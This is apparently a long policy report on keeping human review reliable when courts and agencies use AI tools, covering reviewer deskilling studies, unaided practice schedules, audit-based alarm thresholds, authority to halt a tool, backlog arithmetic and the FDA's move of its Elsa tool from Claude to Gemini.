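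Faulty code often fails visibly and a company can reverse it, but a wrong court judgment may stand for years. A court therefore has more reason to limit how many files each clerk approves in a day, and to accept a backlog when requests exceed that limit. The limit should be based on catch rates measured at different review speeds, because extra minutes don't always help, as with the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second study.

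Rotation, which moves people to different work before their attention fades, has the weakest support of these remedies. None of the experiments described here tested it on document review. The case for it relies on findings that vigilance declines over time and that minds wander during monotonous searches. Switching tasks also wastes time, because a clerk who leaves a 55-page file halfway through has to start again.

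An office could test whether it needs rotation by comparing the share of seeded errors reviewers catch early and late in the day. Reliably detecting a drop from 70% to 50% would take about 93 seeded errors in each period, or nearly four months' worth at 50 a month. Until then, reviewers could change tasks between files, rather than partway through one, with little disruption. Alternating assisted and unaided cases would also give them some practice at working without the AI.

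### Telling reviewers the measured error rate

The simplest way to correct a false belief about the AI's error rate is to give reviewers the real figure from sample audits. In the checking model, correcting a reviewer's belief from 0.5% to the true 5% raises checking time from zero to nearly nine minutes a file. This requires almost nothing beyond the audit, but there is little evidence that people would respond this way, because the direct test used AI reviewers.

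Telling reviewers the true error rate can also make them check less. When Lijo correctly told his AI reviewer that 2% of drafts contained an error, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. A clerk who learns that the AI is right 99% of the time might do the same, even if the remaining 1% contains wrongful judgments. The clerk should therefore also be told how many people the errors affect and what happened to them. With 30,000 requests a year, for example, a 1% error rate means about 300 wrong recommendations.

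A single average error rate also doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose the AI is wrong on 0.2% of 900 ordinary files and 12% of 100 files with handwritten exhibits, an average of 1.38%. A reviewer who knows only the average would spend 2.4 minutes on each file, about 41 hours in all, and miss about 8 errors. A reviewer who knows both rates would skip the ordinary files and spend 13 minutes on each of the others, which would take 22 hours and miss fewer than 3 errors.

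The saving depends on the error rate staying at 0.2%. If a model update raised it to 3%, most of the new errors would be in files that nobody checks, so the office would have to keep auditing a random sample of those files.

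## Keeping the skill to review without AI

Auditing a random sample and taking over when the AI is withdrawn both require people who can still review a file on their own. People call the loss of that ability deskilling, but the word covers three problems. A clerk who read debt files well for years may get worse at it after a year of approving AI recommendations. A clerk hired after the AI arrived may never have learned to read a file without it. And a clerk who can still read files well may not try as hard on the day the AI is down, because the work now feels slow.

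Practice should restore a clerk's faded skill, while a newcomer needs teaching. A clerk who has stopped trying may need only a lighter caseload for the day. An office can find out whether experienced clerks have lost the skill or stopped trying by giving them files they know are a test. If they do as well on these as they did before the AI arrived, but do badly on ordinary unaided files, they still have the skill and aren't using it.

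A drop in performance when the AI is removed doesn't prove that anyone has lost a skill. Suppose clerks catch 85% of defects with the AI and 65% without it. If they also caught 65% before the AI was introduced, they have lost no skill, and the 20-point gap is what the AI contributes. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) distinguishes this immediate drop from the lasting effect of having used a tool. Measuring the lasting effect requires comparing the tool's users with people who spent the same period practising without it.

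### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that experts get worse at working unaided after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes precancerous growths called adenomas. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting adenomas in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. According to Scimex's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the centres introduced the AI and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations afterwards.

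The 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from other changes over the same months. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen with no change in skill. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study doesn't make clear how all the later unaided patients came to be in that group. The study also doesn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, and doctors who rush this step find less.

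Women made up 62% of the earlier patients and 55% of the later ones, which should have raised detection because doctors found adenomas more often in men. After the researchers adjusted for patient characteristics, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before the AI, compared with 27% lower in the raw counts. Adjustment can't account for differences that nobody recorded, though. Following similar doctors at centres without the AI over the same months would have been a much better test. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, therefore classes the result as a signal that needs confirming, not a demonstrated effect.

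If the decline was real, lack of practice is an unlikely cause. The doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and they still did 47% of the study's later examinations (648 of 1,382) without the AI. They may instead have started to search differently. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when the AI was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI's marker could keep searching that way when there is no marker. Similarly, a clerk reviewing documents might keep reading only the pages where the AI usually finds its evidence.

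The Polish figures also show why a court should measure unaided review before it introduces an AI. With the AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, three points above their unaided rate at the time and three points below their unaided rate before they had the AI. Neither difference is statistically significant. Yuichi Mori, one of the study's authors, suggests that earlier trials may have overstated the AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already declined.

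### Three years of data from Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no such decline. Their centre put an AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the centre introduced the AI got better at unaided detection over time. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

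| | Poland | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Centres | Four | One |
| Time with the AI | About three months | Up to three years |
| Unaided examinations analysed | 1,443 | 2,356 |
| Comparison | Before and after the AI arrived | Trend over time |
| Doctors | 19, all very experienced | Strong and weak detectors, but no novices |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Held steady or improved |

The difference in the studies' length could explain why their results conflict. If doctors do worse for a while as they get used to a new tool, a three-month study will find a decline that a three-year study won't. Three years also gives doctors time to learn from the AI what small adenomas look like. However, the Japanese study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. Doctors tend to improve with experience, so their unaided detection might have risen further if they had never used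 it.

Doctors in both studies still did about half of their examinations without AI, so neither study shows what happens to people who use it on every case, as a court or an immigration office probably would.

A letter about the Japanese results, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors working without the AI found more of the larger adenomas and found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. It suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The researchers had matched the two groups of patients but not randomised them, so the difference could also be because the patients examined without AI were sicker. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed at about 0.06 even as overall detection fell. A court that counted every kind of defect together could likewise miss a change in the serious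 ones.

### Pilots

Researchers have studied skill loss in aviation for much longer. Trattner cites a study by Casner and colleagues (2014), which found that flying skills deteriorate in automated cockpits when pilots seldom practise them, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had warned in 1983. Cognitive skills, such as navigating and recalling procedures, declined more than aircraft handling.

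Document review relies almost entirely on cognitive skills. A clerk who hasn't reviewed a file alone for a year can still turn the pages and fill in the checklist at a normal speed, but may have forgotten which missing exhibit would defeat the claim. This loss would be hard to notice because the clerk's work would look the same. But a court can usually postpone a file, whereas a pilot may have only seconds to take over from the autopilot, so reviewers who are merely rusty could look up the rules and work slowly for the first few days.

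### Newcomers who never learn the task

The evidence from people learning something new is stronger, because researchers could randomly assign who used AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these experiments. In one, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers use an unfamiliar programming library for 35 minutes, some with AI and some without. On a quiz immediately afterwards, those who had used AI averaged about 50%, compared with 67% for the others.

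Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics. Students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took unaided. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided this loss. The students with unrestricted access didn't realise they had learned less, so an office can't rely on trainees to say when they need more practice.

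These experiments were short, and the participants were learning mathematics or programming, not how to read a case file. But the school experiment in particular resembles what happens when a new clerk's software marks each legal requirement "Satisfied" before the clerk opens the file. The clerk's work will look good from the first week, and nobody will know whether they could have done it alone.

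People can also learn from using AI. Riva and colleagues describe a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose AI assistant was trained on the best agents' conversations. When the assistant went down, the agents kept part of the productivity they had gained with it. In another experiment, undergraduates who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test, and the gain lasted at least a week. Students who had used the AI to explain ideas kept more of the gain than those who had it write for them. An AI that explained to a new clerk why a defect matters might therefore do less harm to the clerk's skill than one that only gave verdicts.

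In a set of experiments, 1,222 people solved short arithmetic and reading problems, some with an AI assistant that was taken away after about ten minutes. Those who lost the assistant then solved fewer of the remaining problems and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Ten minutes is too short a time to forget arithmetic, so they had probably lost patience rather than skill. If reviewers react the same way, the first day of an AI outage could go badly even in an office where everyone has kept in practice.

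### What is known about lawyers

None of those studies involved people who review documents for a living, though law firms do worry about these reviewers. According to Legal Cheek's *Junior lawyer development at risk as AI takes over volume work* (2026), researchers interviewed 16 senior leaders of large firms, who described document review as part of how junior lawyers used to acquire judgement. The interviews provide informed opinion but didn't measure skill.

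The closest thing to a measurement is a 2026 trial by the economist David Autor and six Google researchers, which gave some of its 133 patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant for three months. Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* reports that the assistant improved their drafts by 0.38 standard deviations after 90 days. All the lawyers then reviewed a patent application without AI. Those with at least seven years' experience did better if they had used the assistant. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than those who hadn't, although their results varied more.

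The trial found no average loss, even among juniors, but it didn't directly test what happens to document reviewers. The assistant helped lawyers write applications and didn't take over the reading that the final task examined. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed everything, which could distort the comparison if different kinds of people dropped out of the two groups. Google paid for the experiment, the firms drafted patents for Google, and no journal has yet reviewed the paper. However, under the plan registered in the AEA RCT Registry as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, two raters were to score each task without knowing who had used AI.

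A shorter trial with law students also found no harm. National Law Review's *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?* describes how some students used AI to summarise legal materials, after which all the students applied the materials to a client's problem without AI. Those who had used AI earlier did better, but they also had better summaries to work from, an advantage that a clerk facing a new file wouldn't have. La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico* gives the number of students as 91 and notes that such a brief experiment can't show what years of use would do.

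It is therefore still unclear whether professional document reviewers lose their skill when they work with AI. To find out, researchers would need to test reviewers' unaided recall before they start using AI, randomly assign some of them to keep working without it, and test everyone again months later.

### A schedule of unaided practice

An office has to decide how its staff should practise before that study is done. In the simplest schedule, the software picks a fixed share of cases at random and hides everything the AI produced on them. Reviewers shouldn't pick the cases themselves, since they would probably choose easy ones when work is slow.

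The table shows what different shares would involve if ten clerks handled the 30,000 default judgment requests that Los Angeles receives in a busy year. It uses the law students' average times of 5.8 minutes a case without AI and 4.3 minutes with it, and the audit's finding that 4% of cases had defects that should have barred judgment.

| Share of cases done unaided | Unaided cases per clerk per year | Defective cases among them | Extra time for the whole office |
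|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 6 | 38 hours |
| 10% | 300 | 12 | 75 hours |
| 25% | 750 | 30 | 188 hours |
| 50% | 1,500 | 60 | 375 hours |

The time needed for unaided review is manageable, but the harm to people whose cases the clerks practise on is a bigger problem. Suppose clerks catch 80% of defective requests with the AI and 60% without it. If they reviewed a tenth of cases unaided, those cases would include 120 defective requests a year. Clerks would miss 48 of them instead of 24, so another 24 people would lose cases that the court should have thrown out.

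The court can avoid most of that harm by having the clerk save an unaided answer before seeing the AI's output, then letting the clerk reconsider. This would take up to 290 hours a year instead of 75, or about nine more hours for each wrongful judgment it prevented. But a clerk who expects the AI to catch mistakes may read less carefully, which would make the unaided review less useful as practice.

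Audits are a better source of practice. If the court blindly re-reviews 50 finished cases a week to measure the AI's error rate, its clerks do 2,600 unaided readings a year, or 260 each for ten clerks. That is almost as many as they would get from a tenth of live cases, and the court already does this work. No decision depends on the clerk's answer alone, and an arbiter already settles the differences, so the clerk finds out what they missed. The court would only need to rotate the work among all its clerks instead of giving it to a specialist team. It should still have them do some live cases unaided, because auditors read more slowly than clerks facing a queue.

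But random cases give clerks very little practice at finding defects. A clerk with 300 unaided cases a year sees about one defective file a month. The office can add closed files with known defects. Two a month per clerk, mixed with clean files so that clerks can't guess, would double or triple the number of defects they see. A baseline study that found 50 defective files would supply about two years of these tests before any clerk had to reread a file.

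The office can also use these files to check whether clerks are keeping the skill, because it already has reference answers for them. If ten clerks each read 24 defective files a year, the office would have 240 results, enough to estimate its overall unaided recall to within about five percentage points, but not to judge individual clerks.

Scores from assisted work can't replace these tests. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when some could ask an AI for help. People who had asked for help did worse alone than their scores in the middle period suggested, and those who hadn't did better. In the last period, the group that had been given easy access to AI help was as accurate as the group that never had AI, but took 112 seconds a puzzle instead of 92. An office should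 therefore record time as well as recall. Clerks who slowed as much would need about a fifth more hours to clear the same queue.

### More practice for trainees

Trainees need a larger share of unaided cases than experienced staff because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. One reasonable rule is to have them work entirely unaided until their recall matches what experienced clerks achieved before the AI was introduced, and then gradually reduce the unaided share. If half of a trainee's 3,000 cases a year were unaided, the reading itself would take less than 40 extra hours, though feedback from a senior colleague would take more time. Riva and colleagues likewise propose that people who are still learning a task try it before seeing the AI's help, but they present this as an idea to test.

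Duane Morris' *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026) describes a similar suggestion from a judge. In an order of September 2026, the US district judge Arun Subramanian warned that over-reliance on AI may stunt young lawyers' development and suggested that firms consider having people write the first draft. Revising that draft with AI also calls for care. When students in the law-student trial used AI to revise memos they had written unaided, the weak memos got better, but the strong ones often got worse. A supervisor should therefore keep a trainee's first answer and assess it separately from the final one.

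Practice files can be invented. In Legal 500's *AI Is Changing How Lawyers Learn. That Can Be A Good Thing* (2026), a lawyer who spoke at an event run by the legal AI company Harvey suggests having AI generate sets of documents with planted privilege issues (privilege is a party's right to withhold certain documents). This would be cheap, but the suggestion comes with no evidence that it works. Real files in which the AI missed something would probably be better practice, just as they make better seeded errors.

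### How much practice is enough

Nobody has established how much unaided work a reviewer needs to stay skilled. The two colonoscopy studies don't answer the question, because doctors in both did about half of their examinations unaided and the results conflicted. Reviewing a tenth of cases without AI is a reasonable starting point, mainly because it adds little work, and the office can raise the share if unaided recall falls below the level it measured before introducing the AI.

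An office could also run its own experiment by randomly assigning some clerks to do 5% of their cases unaided and others 25%. If recall fell from 80% to 60% among the clerks with less practice, the office would need about 82 readings of defective files in each group to detect the drop reliably. Two groups of five clerks, each reading 24 such files a year, would reach that number in about eight months. Detecting a fall to 70% would take nearly 300 readings per group, or about two and a half years. Both estimates ignore differences between clerks, so a real experiment would need more readings. An immigration ministry with hundreds of officials could finish much sooner than a single court.

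The right amount of practice also depends on how the office would use its reviewers. If it plans to withdraw the AI only from files with handwritten exhibits, clerks should practise mostly on those. They should also practise more on rare and serious defects than on common clerical ones, for which a checklist may be enough.

### Feedback that discourages handing over the work

Another approach is to change how people use the AI during ordinary work so that they keep practising. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 704 adults in the UK. Participants practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. During practice, most had an assistant that offered guidance and gave the complete answer only if asked.

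After each practice problem, some participants read a short AI-written message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to notice next time. Others earned ten points for a correct answer reached alone or with general guidance, but only one if they had asked for the complete answer. Another group received both the messages and the points.

| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Score on the unaided test |
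|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Across the groups, AI users who got the feedback asked for fewer complete answers than those who didn't, and scored roughly 66% on the unaided test, compared with 60%. The points had no significant effect on either outcome, but they made people use the assistant less overall.

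The evidence for the feedback is weaker than that sounds. Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. The ordinary 95% interval for the odds of a correct unaided answer runs from 2% lower to 133% higher with feedback, so it narrowly includes the possibility of no effect. People who got feedback also did about as well as those who had never had AI, so at best the feedback prevented a loss. Even that loss is uncertain, because the three-point gap between the AI-only and no-AI groups could easily be due to chance. Everyone took the test in the same session, so the study can't show what they would remember months later.

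Using this in document review would first require changing the software. The participants had to ask for an answer, and fewer than 40% of those with AI alone ever asked for a complete one. A clerk using a tool like the one in Los Angeles sees a verdict on every requirement without asking. An office could hide the verdicts behind a button and tell clerks how often they pressed it before opening the filing. The button alone might provide much of the benefit, since Maier and colleagues think having to ask is one reason their participants lost so little skill.

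## Switching to unaided review and back

Reviewers who can still work alone help only if the office can get its cases to them. Someone has to notice that the AI is failing and stop it. The office then has to deal with half-finished cases, slower work and earlier decisions that may be wrong, and decide when it can use the AI again. An office that hasn't planned for this may have to improvise in a day, as parts of the US government did in March 2026.

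### The FDA's Elsa

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched Elsa, a tool built on large language models, in June 2025. According to the FDA's announcement, Elsa helps staff read, write and summarise, and speeds up reviews of clinical trial protocols.

The best-known claim about Elsa is that it does in six minutes what used to take two to three days. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, attributed this claim to one unnamed reviewer in a video quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*. He later said it concerned the "mundane curation of data" and not judgement, according to pharmaphorum's *Makary* (2025). The launch announcement doesn't include the figure, and no published measurement seems to support it. Some employees told STAT News that Elsa saved them little time. Wagner, in *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes*,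 has since presented the anecdote to drug companies as a general FDA statement about reviewers' tasks.

*Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026) has a more useful figure for planning. FDA officials said at the meeting that staff used to spend about half their time gathering the information they needed for a review. If Elsa did all of that work, staff could complete only half as much without it.

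In 2026, the FDA changed the main language model behind Elsa, which had been Claude. The change began on February 27, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using technology from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The following Monday, the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), cut off employees' direct access to Claude, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. An agency leader told The Hill that thousands of employees had a few hours to save their chats and coding projects.

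Elsa changed more gradually. NOTUS quotes a banner on an internal FDA website announcing that Google's Gemini would become Elsa's primary model, with both Claude and Gemini available in the meantime. The FDA had already listed both models for Elsa in a privacy assessment the previous September (FDA, 2025). By late May, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) described the move to Gemini as complete. The FDA's announcement that month doesn't name the model.

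This was a change from one AI to another, not a fallback to unaided review. The FDA doesn't appear to have published a procedure for working without Elsa. Its two announcements don't include one, and the privacy assessment commits the Elsa team only to notifying users of a major change and asking for feedback. The agency may have an internal procedure, but HHS had not answered questions about the effect on the FDA's work when Fierce Biotech published *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*.

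Working without Elsa has probably become harder since September 2025, when Elsa had no connection to the FDA's databases and reviewers had to find documents themselves. In May 2026, the FDA announced that it was connecting Elsa to a platform that merges more than 40 data sources, and its chief AI officer said Elsa would soon be the "main entrée" to the agency's data. Unless reviewers keep another way to access that data, an outage could leave them without the documents as well as the summaries.

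### Setting the trigger

Some triggers for a fallback, such as an outage, a legal order, a vendor's notice of a new model, or a single invented exhibit, need no statistics. But when the AI becomes less accurate, the office has to decide how many errors in an audit will start a fallback.

Suppose an office handles 2,000 cases a week with an AI that is normally wrong on 5% of them, and blindly re-reviews 100 random cases each week. It finds five errors in an average week, but chance alone will sometimes produce eight or ten. If q is the AI's error rate and c is the number of errors that sets off the alarm, the chance of an alarm in any week is

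P = Σ C(100, k) q^k (1 − q)^(100−k), summed from k = c to k = 100

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from 100. The average wait for an alarm is 1/P weeks. With c at 10, P is 2.8% at the normal error rate and 55% if the rate doubles to 10%. The office would therefore get a false alarm about every 35 weeks, and would take 1.8 weeks on average to notice a doubling.

If the office withdraws the AI for two days to investigate a false alarm, it falls about 208 cases behind, by the capacity calculation below. If the AI's error rate has doubled, each week's delay in raising the alarm allows 100 extra AI errors, and reviewers who catch half of them let 50 wrong decisions through.

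| Alarm rule | Weeks between false alarms | Cases delayed per year by false alarms | Weeks to notice a doubling | Extra errors that escape first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more errors | 8 | 1,380 | 1.3 | 63 |
| 10 or more | 35 | 300 | 1.8 | 91 |
| 12 or more | 230 | 50 | 3.4 | 168 |
| 8 or more, confirmed by 8 or more in a second sample of 100 | 61 | 180 | 1.6 | 79 |
| Running total | 230 | 50 | 2.6 | 131 |

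If one real fault occurs each year, lowering the threshold from ten errors to eight prevents 28 wrong decisions and delays about 1,080 more cases. That is worthwhile if a wrong decision is worse than 38 short delays, which it may well be when someone's wages are at stake. But the confirmed alarm provides most of the benefit with far less delay. It raises fewer false alarms than the ten-error rule and is faster, but requires about 156 extra hours of reading a year.

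The running total starts at zero. Each week the office adds the number of errors it found, subtracts seven, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The alarm sounds when the total reaches six. This rule produces false alarms about as rarely as the 12-error rule but detects a doubling in errors sooner, because several moderately bad weeks add up.

All of these rules are slow to detect small changes. If a fault raises the overall error rate only from 5% to 7%, the ten-error rule takes about six weeks on average to detect it, even if every new error is serious. Serious kinds of error therefore need their own trigger, and one confirmed example may be enough to start an investigation. The FDA is considering comparable checks, including clinicians' review of samples, for medical devices that use generative AI, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026).

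### Who may stop the tool

The 208 cases lost to a two-day stop appear in that week's figures, but the wrong decisions caused by stopping late may never be recorded. A manager responsible for output therefore has a reason to wait for one more week of data. The power to stop the AI should belong to someone who isn't judged on the number of cases completed, such as a head of quality. That person needs a deputy and the ability to switch the tool off without asking the vendor.

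Someone without output targets might stop the AI too readily, because delays don't count against them. Setting the trigger in advance and keeping a public count of false alarms both limit this. Delays also harm applicants and claimants, so the decision should take that harm into account while staying independent of any one manager's targets.

Under HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), the acting chief AI officer helps decide whether to pause or halt "high-impact" uses of AI. The same official leads the effort to remove barriers to using AI, which is a similar conflict even without a quota. The plan also leaves it unclear who could stop Elsa. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* found that HHS had put only two of nearly 450 uses in that category, neither at the FDA. Keller and Heckman's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of "Super Intelligence" in Human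 Foods Program* (2026) reports that the FDA announced two councils in November 2026 to oversee its use of AI. One of them may have the power to stop Elsa.

A reviewer who distrusts an AI summary should not need anyone's permission to set it aside and send that one case for ordinary handling. The Home Office set aside the faulty summaries in its pilot and sent those cases for ordinary handling.

### How much to withdraw

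The office rarely knows the extent of a fault on the first day, so it can start by withdrawing the AI from every case the fault might affect, then restore it for each class of case that passes a check.

Withdrawing the AI from only the affected cases creates a much smaller backlog. If the problem is confined to 100 of 400 daily cases and the team does those first, it falls about 35 cases behind each day instead of 104. But the office must be able to identify the affected cases without relying on the AI. If the AI has trouble reading handwriting, it may also fail to label files as handwritten, so the intake clerks would have to label them.

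### Cases already open

Hiding a faulty summary from a reviewer who has already read it doesn't make the review unaided. The reviewer has learned which facts supposedly matter and may look for evidence to support a conclusion they already hold, as the freelancers who researched an AI's answers seem to have done.

Legal training doesn't fully solve this problem. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) found that some kinds of inadmissible evidence influenced judges even after they had ruled that they must ignore it. The judges managed to disregard other kinds, including a confession obtained in violation of the right to a lawyer. Telling reviewers to forget the AI's summary might therefore work sometimes, but an office can't rely on it.

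| State of the case when the AI stops | What to do |
|---|---|
| Nobody has seen the AI's output | Give it to any reviewer, with the output hidden |
| A reviewer has seen the output, and the AI is offline with no suspected fault | The same reviewer finishes it |
| A reviewer has seen the output, and the fault affects one fact in a known place | The same reviewer checks that fact in the original exhibit |
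| A reviewer has seen the output, and the AI may have left something out | A fresh reader starts from the original documents |
| A decision is ready but hasn't gone out | Hold it and apply the rows above |

Serious cases should get a fresh reader even if the suspected fault looks small. If 40 cases are half read when the AI stops, re-reading all of them takes up less than a seventh of what reviewers can read in a day without it.

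The fresh reader also needs documents that the AI hasn't altered or selected. Elsa 4.0 can turn scanned pages into searchable text, and a reader working from that text would repeat any date Elsa got wrong. An AI-made index, a colleague's notes based on the summary, or a folder of pages the AI selected as relevant can also pass on the AI's mistakes.

Changing models creates a similar problem for reviews that take months. Chew and Yang (2026) warn in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* that if a drug application is reviewed with both models, its record could contain inconsistent AI-written analysis, giving a company grounds to challenge the decision. Recording which model produced each summary would at least let a later reader trace the inconsistency.

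### The backlog

The law students in Los Angeles saved 25.9% of their time with AI. If a team saves the same share and has just enough people for 400 assisted cases a day, then without AI it completes

400 × (1 − 0.259) ≈ 296

Without the AI, the team falls about 104 cases behind each day, or 1,040 in ten days. When the AI returns, the team completes 400 cases a day again, but 400 new ones also arrive, so the backlog stays at 1,040 and every case waits 2.6 working days longer than before the outage. A second outage would add to the backlog.

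A ten-day outage is realistic. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two of its models for all customers after the US government restricted foreigners' access to them, and restored them 18 days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

Reserve staff shorten the recovery. If the team's capacity exceeds its normal needs by a fraction r, it completes 400(1 + r)(1 − 0.259) cases a day during the outage and clears 400r cases of backlog a day afterwards.

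| Reserve | Cases completed per day without AI | Backlog after ten days | Working days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 296 | 1,040 | Never |
| 5% | 311 | 890 | 44 |
| 10% | 326 | 740 | 19 |
| 20% | 356 | 440 | 6 |
| 35% | 400 | None | None |

The saving could be larger than 25.9%. If losing the AI halved output, a team with no reserve would be 2,000 cases behind after ten days. Staff who were out of practice would also work more slowly.

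A 35% reserve is hard to justify if outages are rare, but the auditors may already supply part of it. Auditing 100 cases a week takes about 23.5 hours at 14.1 minutes each. At the students' pace of 4.3 minutes, 2,000 assisted cases take about 143 hours, so the auditors amount to a reserve of roughly 16%. While the AI is off, they have no new output to audit and can review cases instead, which would cut the ten-day backlog to about 550 cases. They have to return to auditing when the AI comes back, though, so they can't clear the remaining cases.

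An office that cuts staff because the AI saves time gives up this protection. HHS dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025, before Elsa's launch, and later rehired some. Athni warns that such cuts could leave the agency with too few people to check the AI's output.

Longer deadlines burden the office least, because a backlog of 1,040 cases means a wait of only 2.6 days. A debt court could usually tell plaintiffs to wait that long. An outage of 60 working days would add nearly 16 days, which an asylum applicant in detention would find harder to accept. Any extension has to end, or the office will carry the backlog into the next outage.

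Triage lets the team decide the most urgent cases on time by delaying only the others. If 100 of the 400 daily cases are urgent, the team can finish them all and still review 196 of the other 300. The office should rank cases by facts it can see at intake, such as detention or the amount claimed, because the AI's risk score may also be faulty. It also needs to set a maximum wait, or some ordinary cases will never be reviewed. Approving the remaining cases unread would clear the backlog, but a debt court that did this would grant every defective request among them.

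A simpler, older tool recovers some of the lost speed. If a keyword search and a date calculator save 10% of the unaided time, the team completes about 329 cases a day and is roughly 710 behind after ten days. Reviewers using the older tool are still assisted, so the office needs to test it beforehand on its baseline cases. A second language model could save more time, as Gemini may have done for Elsa's users, but it might make the same errors as the first.

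For most offices, a reserve of about 10%, with triage and a short extension, looks more sensible than paying for enough staff to avoid any delay. But if some cases could suffer irreparable harm from even a short delay, the office should keep enough reserve to decide them on time.

### The look-back review

While the team works through new cases, it also has to re-examine old ones. Suppose the last clearly normal audit was four weeks before the switch, and the office has made 8,000 decisions since then. If the AI's error rate doubled just after that audit and reviewers caught half of the extra errors, about 200 extra wrong decisions have gone out. Re-reading all 8,000 files would take the whole team 27 working days at its unaided pace, and it would decide no new cases in that time.

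Finding out where the fault occurs makes this manageable. If the AI has been misreading handwritten exhibits, and a tenth of files contain them, the office needs to re-read 800 files, which takes less than three days. The readers must not be the people who made the original decisions. They will also miss some errors, finding 120 of the 200 at 60% recall, although they should do better than usual because they know what to look for.

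The office should also sample the other 7,200 files in case the fault is wider than it seems. If 300 random files contain no error of the new kind, the office can be about 95% sure that no more than 1% of the 7,200 do, which could still mean 72 files. It has to count only errors of the new kind, since the sample will also contain ordinary mistakes unrelated to the fault.

The order in which an institution reviews cases matters as much as how many it reviews. A court should start with judgments that creditors haven't yet enforced, because it can still prevent harm in those cases. An immigration office should start with people facing removal.

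A look-back depends on knowing what the AI showed each reviewer. Elsa stores users' prompts and its responses, according to the privacy assessment, so the FDA might be able to reconstruct what its reviewers saw. HHS employees who had a few hours to save their Claude chats may not have kept such a record. The office should therefore store the AI's output and the model version with each case, where a vendor's shutdown can't remove them.

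### Bringing the AI back

The growing backlog puts pressure on the office to restore the AI too early, so the office should set the conditions for restoring it in advance. Someone has to find the cause of the fault and fix it. The repaired tool must then correctly handle both the files that exposed the fault and a random set of new ones.

For the new files, suppose the normal error rate is 5% and the office wants to avoid restoring a tool that is still wrong on 10%. It could check the tool's answers on 200 files and restore it only if 13 or fewer are wrong. A properly repaired tool would pass about 87% of the time, and one still at 10% about 6% of the time. Reading the 200 files would take 47 hours at 14.1 minutes each. An FDA official told the meeting Turow describes that answers can vary from one query to the next, so the office should also run some of the files through the tool several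 times.

The office can run this test during the fallback by having the AI process the live cases while reviewers decide them without seeing its output. The office still needs separate reference readings to judge the AI's answers.

A replacement model needs the same test. Chew and Yang argue that replacing Claude with Gemini meant re-engineering and revalidating how Elsa retrieves and summarises documents. They may overstate how unprepared the FDA was, since Gemini had already been in Elsa for at least five months. Turow reports that the FDA has a framework, REN Bench, for checking models' output against the agency's own data. He doesn't say whether Gemini passed such a check before it became the primary model.

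When an office regains permission to use an AI tool, it should still check for changes made while the tool was unavailable, because permission isn't evidence that the tool works. This situation arose on March 26, 2026, when a federal judge blocked the order against Anthropic, and the agency that runs the US government's shared AI service announced that it would restore the company's models (GSA, 2026).

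The office can then bring the AI back in stages, starting with low-stakes cases and a larger weekly audit. One person should be able to stop the tool, but restarting it should require two people, including someone who isn't responsible for output. The office should also tell reviewers what went wrong and what the new error rate is.

### Hospital outages and a drill for document review

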